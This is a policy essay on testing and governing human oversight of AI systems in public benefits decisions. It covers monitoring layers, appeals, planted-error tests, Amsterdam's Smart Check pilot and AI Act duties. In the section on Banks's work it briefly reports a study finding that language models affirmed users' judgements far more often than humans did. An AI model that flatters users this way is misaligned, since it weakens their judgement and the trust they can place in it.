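Under the draft rule, a caseworker who finds three errors of the same kind in a month can halt recommendations on such claims. This works only if one caseworker happens to see all three and recognises what they have in common. Caseworkers would also miss any errors among the 6,000 grants that nobody reads. A public authority therefore needs people who look at the system from other positions, and a reliable way for them to report what they find.

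### Four layers

| Layer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One claimant's documents, letters and phone calls | How often the same error happens to other people |
| Central monitoring team | Overrides, appeals and refusal rates across offices and groups | Facts that never entered the records |
| Senior official who answers for the system | Costs, targets, legal advice and reports from staff | Individual claims, and anything staff are afraid to report |
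| Outside bodies | Complaints, and comparisons between agencies | Most daily work, until somebody complains or an inspection begins |

The monitoring team should not report to the manager who runs the queue, because its most useful findings will slow the queue down.

Outside bodies have different powers. A regulator can demand documents and sometimes impose fines, and an auditor checks whether the agency's figures are right. An ombudsman investigates complaints but can usually only recommend a remedy. A court can order a remedy, but only after somebody sues. All of them rely heavily on what the agency tells them, which is why Australian officials could mislead the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

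Only the senior official can withdraw the system, change the policy behind it or pay for more staff. When nobody at that level answers for a system, the blame can fall on the people who use it. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a system into use.

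A senior official should sign a document before an AI system makes its first recommendation. The document should state the reasons for using the system, the error rate the agency accepts, and the evidence that staff can catch errors.

### How a finding travels

Suppose a caseworker overrides a refusal because the system treated a self-employed plumber's turnover as his income. She selects "income misread" from a list of reasons and explains the error in a sentence. The monitoring team sorts the week's overrides and finds nine with that reason, from five caseworkers, all on claims by self-employed people. It then checks 50 randomly chosen claims by self-employed people, including grants and refusals that nobody questioned, and finds ten wrong recommendations.

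The team informs the senior official, who suspends recommendations for self-employed claimants and sends the evidence to the provider. The agency reopens earlier refusals in that group. If the fault presents a risk to fundamental rights, the AI Act also requires the agency to inform the market surveillance authority. The team tells the caseworkers what it found, so that they know their overrides had an effect and can recognise the error if it returns.

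The agency could have failed to find or fix the fault at several points. If caseworkers had only been able to write free text, nobody could easily have counted the overrides. If the team had seen statistics but not files, it could not have checked the 50 claims. If the official had put the report aside until the backlog was smaller, the fault would have continued to affect about 100 people a month. Each step therefore needs a named recipient, a deadline and a written answer, even if the agency decides to do nothing.

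### Errors that only the claimant notices

A claimant often knows facts that the agency has no record of, such as the date she really left a job. She can correct the agency only if she learns which fact counted against her. Crick points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision, and that a general explanation of a system may not help them understand the decision in their own case. A useful refusal letter would state that the system recommended refusal, give the monthly income it used, and explain how to correct that figure.

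Appeals then show the agency some of the errors its staff missed. Suppose caseworkers review all 3,000 recommended refusals, correct 40% of the 150 wrong ones and wrongly change 3% of the others. They leave 90 people wrongly refused and about 2,765 rightly refused. If one in five of the wrongly refused and one in twenty of the rightly refused appeal, the agency receives 18 justified appeals and 138 unjustified ones. Almost nine in ten appeals fail, which could falsely reassure a manager, because 72 people with a good case never appealed and people who wrongly received money had no reason to.

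Appeals therefore help to identify the kinds of errors being made, though they are a poor guide to how many there are. If nine of the 18 successful appeals come from self-employed people, who make only 5% of claims, the monitoring team can look for a problem in how those claims are handled. After each successful appeal, somebody must also check who else had the same problem. The Australian department never did this after it lost cases at the tribunal.

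Confident claimants may be the most likely to appeal, as Huq feared. The team could therefore telephone 50 people each month, chosen at random from those who were refused and did not appeal. At twenty minutes a call, this would take about 17 hours a month.

A right of appeal is less useful for getting people to accept AI. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, and participants still fundamentally rejected AI.

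### How many caseworkers?

In the most familiar design, a person reviews every case. If an authority receives 10,000 claims a month and each review takes six minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time caseworkers working 140 hours a month each. At twenty minutes per claim, they take 3,333 hours, or about 24 caseworkers.

The agency could instead keep the twenty minutes and review fewer claims. The table below keeps the detection rate at 40% and the false override rate at 3% throughout. As before, the system recommends 3,000 refusals and 7,000 grants and gets 5% of each wrong. Suppose it can also identify 2,000 claims it is uncertain about (600 refusals and 1,400 grants), and that it gets 15% of each wrong.

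| Claims reviewed for 20 minutes | Caseworkers needed | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 24 | 290 | 295 | 585 |
| The 3,000 refusals | 7 | 90 | 435 | 525 |
| The 2,000 uncertain claims | 5 | 150 | 281 | 431 |
| All refusals and the 1,400 uncertain grants | 10 or 11 | 126 | 351 | 477 |

At these rates, reviewing every claim costs the most and produces the most errors. It nearly doubles the number of wrongful refusals, because caseworkers turn 3% of the 6,650 correct grants into refusals. Reviewing only refusals leaves the fewest people wrongly refused, but takes seven caseworkers, as many as spending six minutes on every claim. Reviewing only uncertain claims leaves the fewest errors overall but does not reduce wrongful refusals.

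If caseworkers were more accurate, catching 60% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changing only 1% of the correct ones, reviewing every claim would instead leave the fewest errors, at 295. This would need 17 more caseworkers than reviewing only refusals, and each further error avoided would take about 16 hours of work. An agency should measure these rates for its own caseworkers before it hires anyone.

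According to the EDPS, a system that detects high uncertainty may still carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to hand the case to a person. The EDPS wants a welfare system to alert an operator when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. But the system may also misread self-employed people's income without detecting any uncertainty. Those errors won't be among the uncertain claims sent for review, so the agency still needs to check a random sample of the rest.

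Leaving caseworkers to pick the difficult claims may be no better. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI system's advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the system.

This is a serious objection to case-by-case review when the system is better than its overseers and both have the same information. It is weaker when a caseworker has information the system lacks, such as a payslip. It also leaves open who decides whether the system is good enough to defer to.

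### Permission before use

Green argues that an agency should have to prove in public that human oversight works before using an AI system. Without such evidence, he would presume that the oversight is ineffective.

Under his proposal, the agency first writes a report. He would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, whatever the evidence. Whether other uses are acceptable depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By "trustworthy" he means that tests show it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and that outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development process. The more harm an error could do, the stricter the tests must be. The table applies his scheme to the benefits agency.

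| | Little discretion, such as whether income is below a fixed limit | Much discretion, such as whether someone had "good cause" to leave a job |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy system | The system decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy system | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

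If people will work with the system, the agency must also test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will do the job. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before a system was used. The agency must also plan how to monitor overseers once the system is in use, because judges have been found to change how they use algorithms over time.

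The agency then publishes the report, and a democratic body or the public reviews it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before city departments there use a surveillance technology, they must report on its uses, effects and governance, discuss it at an open council meeting, and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a planned rule, invites comments and has to justify its final version in light of them.

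Laux sees much merit in requiring such evidence, but cautions that a report full of test results could give the false impression that questions of fairness are settled. People can agree that fewer injuries are better, but they disagree about what makes a benefits decision fair.

### What happened in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did much of what Green's first stage would require, and its model still failed. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had made that choice until then, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, left out gender, nationality and age, and obtained approval from its data protection officer, a data commission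 and the consultancy Deloitte.

Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In the city's first tests, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The data team reweighted past cases in the training data, which removed most of this difference. The team had also tested the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. On paper, the corrected model now looked fairer than the caseworkers.

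In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the old process but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also biased in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but the new bias was harder to explain. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

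No single employee could have seen this bias, because employees judged separately whether each flag was justified. The pattern appeared only when analysts compared those judgements by gender and nationality. A senior official then had both the evidence and the power to act on it, which is how the layers should work together.

It is less clear that a vote beforehand would have helped. City councillors heard of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked. But if the council had voted then, it could reasonably have approved the pilot, because the model's measured bias had been largely removed and internal tests showed 20% better accuracy. The decisive evidence came from the live pilot, so approval should cover only a limited trial, followed by a second vote on the results.

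The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which comes to more than €330 per application in the pilot. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the city could have hired people to talk to residents instead. After the pilot, the city went back to the caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story. A monitoring team should examine people's unaided decisions as carefully as the system's, because withdrawing a system may bring back a process that was already flawed.

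### Registers and inventories

The Netherlands publishes descriptions of public-sector algorithms in its national Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data the model used, the impact assessments the city carried out and the steps employees took after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The first check could spare a wrongly flagged applicant the investigation, and the later steps could prevent a wrongful refusal. But if the first employee upheld a mistaken flag, the applicant still faced an investigation, which might involve bank statements and a home visit.

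The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check gives the model's status as "out of use". But its September 2025 version, dated almost two years after the city ended the pilot, still describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry omits the pilot's results, so a resident could learn from the register that Smart Check existed, but not why the city abandoned it. A register would be more useful if authorities had to add the results of each trial and the reason for any withdrawal.

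American federal agencies publish inventories too. They disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. White House memorandum M-25-21 requires the larger agencies to convene boards of senior officials to govern their use of AI. These boards can use the inventories to see which systems are in use, but they also need evidence of how well each one works.

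New York State's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act*, signed in December 2024, covered software that supports human decisions as well as software that replaces them. It made meaningful human review a condition of use and required impact assessments. In February 2025, before these two requirements took effect, the legislature repealed them and instead created a public inventory of state agencies' AI systems.

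A second act, signed in December 2025, restored impact assessments and some human review. It extended them to every government agency, which in the New York State Senate's text includes counties, school districts, and police and fire districts. The legislature repealed these rules in February 2026, again before they had applied.

New York kept the inventory and the protections for public employees, which now also cover local government. An agency may not use an AI system to displace staff or take over their existing duties. The state kept a person in the "warm body" role, one of nine that Crootof and colleagues identified, but dropped the rules that would have given that person something to check.

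### The AI Act's impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public authorities to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The authority must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, or on one by the provider, but must update anything that has changed.

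The authority sends the results to the market surveillance authority and puts a summary in the EU's database. It does not need anyone's approval, and it does not have to test its overseers or let claimants comment. The assessment resembles the report in Green's first stage, but without the experiments or the public decision that follows.

Amsterdam carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment for Smart Check, but neither prevented the bias in the pilot. The city protected residents by being ready to stop if it could not show that the model was fair. The benefits agency could make its assessment more useful by writing down in advance which results would end the system's use. A manager would then find it much harder to explain away a bad result.

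### Six principles of distrust

Laux's "institutionalised distrust" draws on democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers exist because officials may fail. Laux's approach has six principles.

| Principle | A possible use in the benefits agency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence that the system and its overseers perform well | Nobody may agree on how to measure fairness |
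| Periodical mandates | Change the outside auditor every three years | A new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide whether to restart a halted system | Members may copy one another or grow more extreme |
| Limited competence of institutions | One body audits the system and another checks the auditor | Power may pass to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal and go to court | They need reasons and evidence to succeed |
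| Transparency | Explain in plain language how oversight works and what tests found | Publication does not guarantee understanding |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who depends on the provider for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rotating auditors removes that reason but also loses the auditor who knows the system best. Laux accepts such trade-offs and suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

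He also questions the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification. A second person can guard against a dishonest colleague, but two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgements. He would add a third person if the aim is accuracy.

These principles do more to counter bad incentives than to make overseers more capable. For example, a rotating panel of three people will still judge income poorly if none of them has ever seen a payslip.

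### The people around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that caseworkers develop expertise through work with other people, and that it is not an individual skill they can apply to any system. On her account, the quality of oversight therefore depends on relations among caseworkers, between caseworkers and developers, and between caseworkers and the people affected by their decisions.

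She expects AI to weaken the first of these. A caseworker who has a confident score or a fluent summary has less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. An official who gets used to agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

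Relations with developers matter because developers may not understand how an office works, and caseworkers cannot repair a model. Banks wants developers to study workplaces rather than only interview experts, and wants caseworkers to help collect and correct data and monitor the model. In the benefits agency, the caseworker who noticed the plumber's turnover could show the provider's engineers which line of the tax form the system misread.

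Her essay presents a theory supported by research on expertise and on language models, but it does not test whether closer relations raise the detection rate. Trying the idea would take little time, though. A weekly one-hour meeting about difficult claims would take seven caseworkers about 30 hours a month in total, or 3% of their time. Amsterdam's experience gives some support for involving the people affected. The Participation Council did not have data scientists' tools, but it warned of discrimination before the first test revealed any. The Max Planck Society likewise reports a call for development processes that include vulnerable groups.

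Banks relies on people who know and talk to each other, but Laux worries about what happens when they become too comfortable with each other. A caseworker who eats lunch with a colleague may hesitate to overrule her. The agency can reduce this problem by having caseworkers record their judgements independently before discussing them.

### Delay, cost and capture

All these arrangements take time, and people wait while the agency prepares its reports. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of New York's law, argues that AI could cut backlogs and improve services at lower cost. It cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that saving one minute on each of 143 million repetitive British government transactions would free 1,200 person-years of work annually. The Manhattan Institute mainly criticises the protection of jobs, but the objection about delay also applies to impact assessments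 and public votes. The sponsor's memorandum for the first amendment to New York's law described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome.

The full procedure need not apply to every system, which partly answers this objection. Green limits it to high-stakes uses, so an agency could introduce letter-sorting software without a public vote. For a system that refuses benefits, a few months' delay does little harm compared with another Robodebt. The comparison is less persuasive when the existing process is itself slow and biased. In that case, the agency should have to justify keeping the old process as well as adopting the new system.

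Capture means that an interested group gains control of the body meant to check it. Providers are the obvious danger, since they have the technical knowledge and sometimes choose the auditor. But staff also have interests. Unions helped draft New York's amendments, and the Manhattan Institute considers the result a job-protection law. The institute also acknowledges that there is too little record of the negotiations to explain why the rules on human review disappeared.

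A public vote does not rule out capture either. Councillors may follow their party, and organised groups have more time to send comments than a single parent claiming benefits. Publishing every proposed change, with its author and reasons, would at least make influence easier to see. Independent funding would help claimants' advocates answer the provider's experts.

### What the contract must secure

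Most of these layers depend on information the provider holds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers' duties without dealing adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A purchase contract can fill part of that gap by linking what the provider supplies to how the agency's staff will use it.

| The contract should secure | Because |
|---|---|
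| Searchable logs, kept until the last date for an appeal | The monitoring team and the courts need to reconstruct decisions |
| Error rates on the agency's own past claims, by group and type of claim | A good average can hide a fault that affects self-employed people |
| Notice of updates, and the right to test or refuse them | An update can introduce new errors and make training obsolete |
| Copies of each version with its training and test data | Auditors must be able to repeat earlier results |
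| Access for auditors, regulators and courts | A provider may otherwise withhold the method as a trade secret |
| A deadline for correcting faults that staff report | Caseworkers cannot repair the model themselves |
| The right to suspend all or part of the system without a penalty | A fee for stopping would discourage the agency from acting |

Amsterdam developed Smart Check itself and could give journalists several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. This let outsiders examine the model without seeing anyone's file. It also revealed that the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

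An agency that buys a commercial system can offer outsiders the same access only if the provider agrees. The agency should secure this agreement before signing the contract, while it can still choose another provider.

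## How can an authority tell whether oversight works?

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that overseers change. A low rate can mean that the system is seldom wrong or that the overseers are not paying attention. If two agencies each receive 10,000 recommendations a month and caseworkers in both override 1% of them, those in one agency may still be checking less carefully than those in the other.

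| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 120 | 900 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 90 | 90 |
| Correct ones wrongly changed | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 10% |
| Errors left | 40 | 820 |

Re-examining the overrides would not reveal the difference, since 90 out of 100 were right in each agency. The second agency's problem is that 810 of the 9,900 recommendations its caseworkers accepted were wrong. VioGén's 95% agreement rate is ambiguous for the same reason.

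A high override rate does not show that oversight works either, because people may be overriding the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining override rates with qualitative reviews of individual cases.

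An authority cannot learn much by asking overseers how well they are doing. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks.

### Planting errors

Airports have long tested screeners more directly, with software called Threat Image Projection. It adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The hit rate, which corresponds to the detection rate, is the share of fake items that a screener spots. The fakes may also improve vigilance,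 because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners with higher hit rates were more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But screeners found the fakes more often than the smuggled items, so the hit rate overstates the share of real threats they would catch.

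One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Buser and colleagues also found that hit rates at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the fakes.

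The airport's data did not include a usable false alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends planting known errors in otherwise verified cases and counting false alarms as well as misses. A benefits agency needs the false alarm rate because a caseworker who overrode everything would catch every planted error. The invented agency could run such a test as follows.

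1. The monitoring team chooses a type of error, such as misread self-employed income. The result will apply only to that type.
2. The team invents claimants and writes complete files for them. Two experienced caseworkers independently agree on the right decision for each.
3. It attaches wrong recommendations to some files and correct ones to others. Otherwise anyone who recognised a planted file would know that it contained an error.
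4. It adds a few files a day to the ordinary queue. Caseworkers know that planted files exist, but not which ones they are.
5. It counts the wrong recommendations they override and the correct ones they change.
6. It tells the caseworkers how they did and retires the files.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If caseworkers catch a share p of n planted errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is one half, so keeping it within ten percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96, planted errors. Keeping it within five points requires about 384. An agency whose caseworkers catch 48 of 96 planted errors can conclude that their detection rate for that type of error is probably between 40% and 60%.

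If the agency didn't plant errors, it would have to re-examine about 1,920 real claims to find 96 wrong recommendations, because only one in twenty is wrong. At twelve minutes each, that would take 384 hours. Caseworkers can review 96 files with planted errors in about 19 hours, although somebody has to write the files first.

An agency that wants to compare groups needs a separate set of planted errors for each one. With 96 planted errors for self-employed claimants and 96 for employees, the margin of error for the difference between the two detection rates is about 14 points, so rates of 45% and 55% would not establish that caseworkers protect one group less well. Measuring the difference to within ten points takes about 192 planted errors per group.

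Judging individual caseworkers takes more planted errors than judging the office as a whole. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough grouping, provided the test was not too easy. When results have consequences for the individual, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the period. If seven caseworkers share 96 planted errors, each gets about 14, which is too few to assess any one of them, although the test can still assess the office.

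Planted files are less useful for measuring the false override rate. If caseworkers wrongly changed 3% of 96 correct recommendations, the margin of error would be more than three percentage points. Under the review formula, a difference that small can determine whether checking reduces errors or adds them. The agency can instead measure this rate from real claims. If caseworkers override only 100 recommendations a month, a second person can re-examine all of them in 20 hours.

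The two rates together also separate skill from willingness to override. Gan and Gan use a standard index of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An office that catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct recommendations has an index of about 1.6. One that catches 60% and wrongly changes 10% has an index of about 1.5. The second office catches more errors because its caseworkers override more readily, and they are no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. Overriding at random gives an index of zero. An office with a low index needs better evidence or training, but an office with a good index and a low detection rate may need a different standard for overriding.

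### Keeping planted errors away from real people

AESIA describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. For example, it might propose an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official would have to reject it and give the right range. AESIA says the provider should make this mode available only in test environments, because using it in live work could lead to a real error. If a caseworker missed a wrong refusal planted in a real claim, somebody could lose their rent money. The agency using the system can run these tests before the system goes live and later for training.

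The drawback is that people who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than they do on an ordinary afternoon. Invented claimants in the live queue give a more realistic result without putting a wrong recommendation on anyone's claim. This goes further than AESIA recommends, so it needs its own safeguards:

- The software blocks every payment, letter and data transfer from a planted file.
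- The monitoring team keeps a list of planted files and accounts for each one at the end of the day.
- The agency excludes the files from its statistics and from any data used to train the system.
- A member of the team answers calls and letters to the invented claimants, since the draft rule tells caseworkers to ask about missing facts.

Planted files can still harm real claimants by delaying their cases. Reviewing 96 wrong and 96 correct planted files takes about 38 hours, or about 13 hours a month if the agency spreads them over a quarter.

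### A second look at real claims

Planted errors cover only the types of error that somebody thought of. To find others, the agency can have a second person review a random sample of completed claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of the cases in which the overseer agreed with the system.

The second review should be blind. An experienced caseworker from another office decides the claim using the claimant's documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. A third person settles any disagreement. If 20 of 400 decisions turn out to be wrong, the agency's final error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The agency can then correct those 20 decisions, which helps some claimants.

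A sample of 400 gives only a rough detection rate, because it contains about 20 wrong recommendations. It will also miss errors that both caseworkers make, for example because they had the same training or a document in the file is wrong.

The agency can also learn from errors discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies, proposes recording each defect found in AI-generated work, its severity, how long it took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the work. A benefits agency could keep the same record for errors found on appeal. This costs little, but it leaves out errors that nobody discovers.

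### With and without human review

An agency that logs both the recommendation and the final decision can use the blind sample to count the errors in each. If 20 of the recommendations and 35 of the final decisions were wrong, the caseworkers are probably introducing more errors than they correct.

The draft rule for the invented agency also creates a randomised experiment. Caseworkers review 1,000 randomly chosen grants a month, while the other 6,000 take effect unread. Because the choice is random, a later difference in error rates between the two groups is probably due to the review. To measure that difference to within one percentage point, the agency would need to check about 3,600 grants from each group, so it could quickly detect only a large effect. It should not run the same experiment on refusals, because some people would lose the protection of a review.

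Outcomes, where an authority can measure them, are better evidence than a colleague's opinion of the decision. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county. Teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and could consult an algorithm's risk score for a randomly chosen group of them. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The hospital records came from outside the agency, so the agency's view of its own decisions could not affect the result.

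The trial compared social workers with and without the algorithm's score. Testing the algorithm without people was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed alone. They concluded that social workers with the score probably prevented harm better and treated groups more fairly than the algorithm would have alone. This is encouraging evidence for oversight by people who have information of their own, but the comparison that matters most for oversight is based on an estimate.

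### Can staff manage without the system?

If the agency halts the system, caseworkers have to decide claims by hand, and a test of how well they work with the system does not show whether they can. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several medical centres. Before doctors began using AI to find growths called adenomas, they found at least one in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was observational, so loss of skill may not be the only cause.

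They recommend testing the same people with and without the automated aid, and suggest adapting the American rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The agency could similarly require caseworkers to do at least as much unaided work as they need to maintain a chosen detection rate.

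Outside auditors can check whether this practice takes place. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 a government inspector general found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did. An auditor of a benefits agency should therefore ask for figures on how often the practice takes place, as well as the policy, and should choose which claims to re-examine. With legal permission, the auditor could also test the whole process, including how the agency records documents, by submitting invented claims through the public website, much as airport testers try to smuggle knives through security.

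### From checklist to experiment

A regulator faces the same problem when deciding whether an agency's oversight is "effective" under Article 14 of the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests.

| Test | What the tester does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Confirms that training took place and that a stop button exists | An agency can pass although its overseers catch few errors, and no list is complete |
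| Trial of the overseers | Has them monitor the system for a set period and counts the errors they detect and correct | It needs specialists, and the result may not hold elsewhere or after an update |
| Experiment comparing designs | Tries different explanations, for example, to see which helps most | One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion |
| Combination | Starts with a checklist and adds a trial if the result is unclear | A misleading but clear pass would not lead to a trial |

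The last weakness is the most serious in practice, because a well-organised agency could meet every item on the checklist while its caseworkers miss nine errors in ten. It would be safer to require a small test with planted errors even when every item is met.

Some requirements are hard to test by any method. Langer and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness conflict, so there may be no agreed right answer against which to score an overseer. It is also unclear how to test whether somebody "remains aware" of automation bias. The draft European standard may eventually help, but without concrete criteria almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an agency could justify in hindsight whatever it did as the best possible option.

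### What counts as working

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. Each requires a different test.

| Level | What overseers achieve | A test for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | They take over safely when the system fails or reaches its limits | Have caseworkers decide a set of claims without it |
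| Error detection | They notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override | Plant errors |
| Synergy | They override wrong outputs and accept correct ones, ideally so well that people and system together beat either alone | Compare the errors of the system, the caseworkers and both together |

An agency could pass at one level and fail at another. For example, its caseworkers might decide claims competently by hand but rarely question the AI system's recommendations.

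The framework also helps to explain a bad result. One of the conditions named by Sterz and colleagues is that overseers have the information they need. The framework divides this condition into three parts: the information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. If caseworkers miss a planted error, the monitoring team can check whether the payslip was in the file and whether the caseworkers opened and understood it. The team can also check whether the caseworkers could have overridden the recommendation.

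Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees what, and they tried it in four fields. In a hiring example, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The template describes how oversight is arranged but does not measure how many errors that oversight catches, and Gaube and colleagues consider how to evaluate oversight an unsolved problem.

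### What a log can prove

Suppose a log records that at 10:02 the system recommended refusing a claim and at 10:14 a caseworker approved the refusal. The log may satisfy part of the AI Act's duty to record events, but it does not show that the caseworker had the authority to reject the recommendation or that the refusal letter was sent only after the approval.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can establish a legal fact about particular events only if it identifies each event's legal category and the relationship between the events on which the fact depends. The paper is about AI agents, but the argument applies equally to a benefits system. To show that a person could intervene in a decision, the log must therefore record who had the power to override it at that moment and how long they had before it took effect. Making the log longer or tamper-proof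 does not supply this information.

Janssen presents these as necessary conditions. A log that meets them may still be false or incomplete, or may record a case in which the caseworker had full power to intervene but never read the file. He has designed an experiment in which expert panels try to answer legal questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. The criterion also does not cover patterns, such as discrimination. An agency therefore needs to test whether oversight worked, in addition to keeping good logs that show it was possible.

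### When to pause the system

The agency should decide in advance which test result triggers a pause, based on how much harm it can justify. The invented agency's system produces 150 wrong refusals a month. If caseworkers catch 60% of them, 60 people a month are still wrongly refused a benefit. If the agency decides it can't justify more than that, its minimum detection rate for wrongful refusals is 60%.

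With 96 planted wrongful refusals, the rule could then be:

| Planted errors caught | Action |
|---|---|
| 47 or fewer | Pause recommendations to refuse, because even the top of the margin is below 60% |
| 48 to 57 | Repeat the test within a month with new files, and meanwhile have a second person review every refusal |
| 58 or more | Continue, and test again next quarter and after each major update |

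A pause should also follow if a clear gap in detection rates leaves a group of claimants below the minimum, or if the log cannot show that caseworkers were able to intervene before refusals took effect. If a planted file leads to a real payment or letter, the agency should stop the test at once and find out how the file left the test.

If the tests show instead that caseworkers add more errors than they correct, the fault may lie in the review rather than the system. The agency should then change how caseworkers work before it decides whether to stop using the system. It could also require caseworkers who miss too many planted errors to retrain and pass a test before they resume reviewing. Many airports do this under EU rules with screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate. To judge individual caseworkers fairly, the agency would need far more than 14 planted errors for each.

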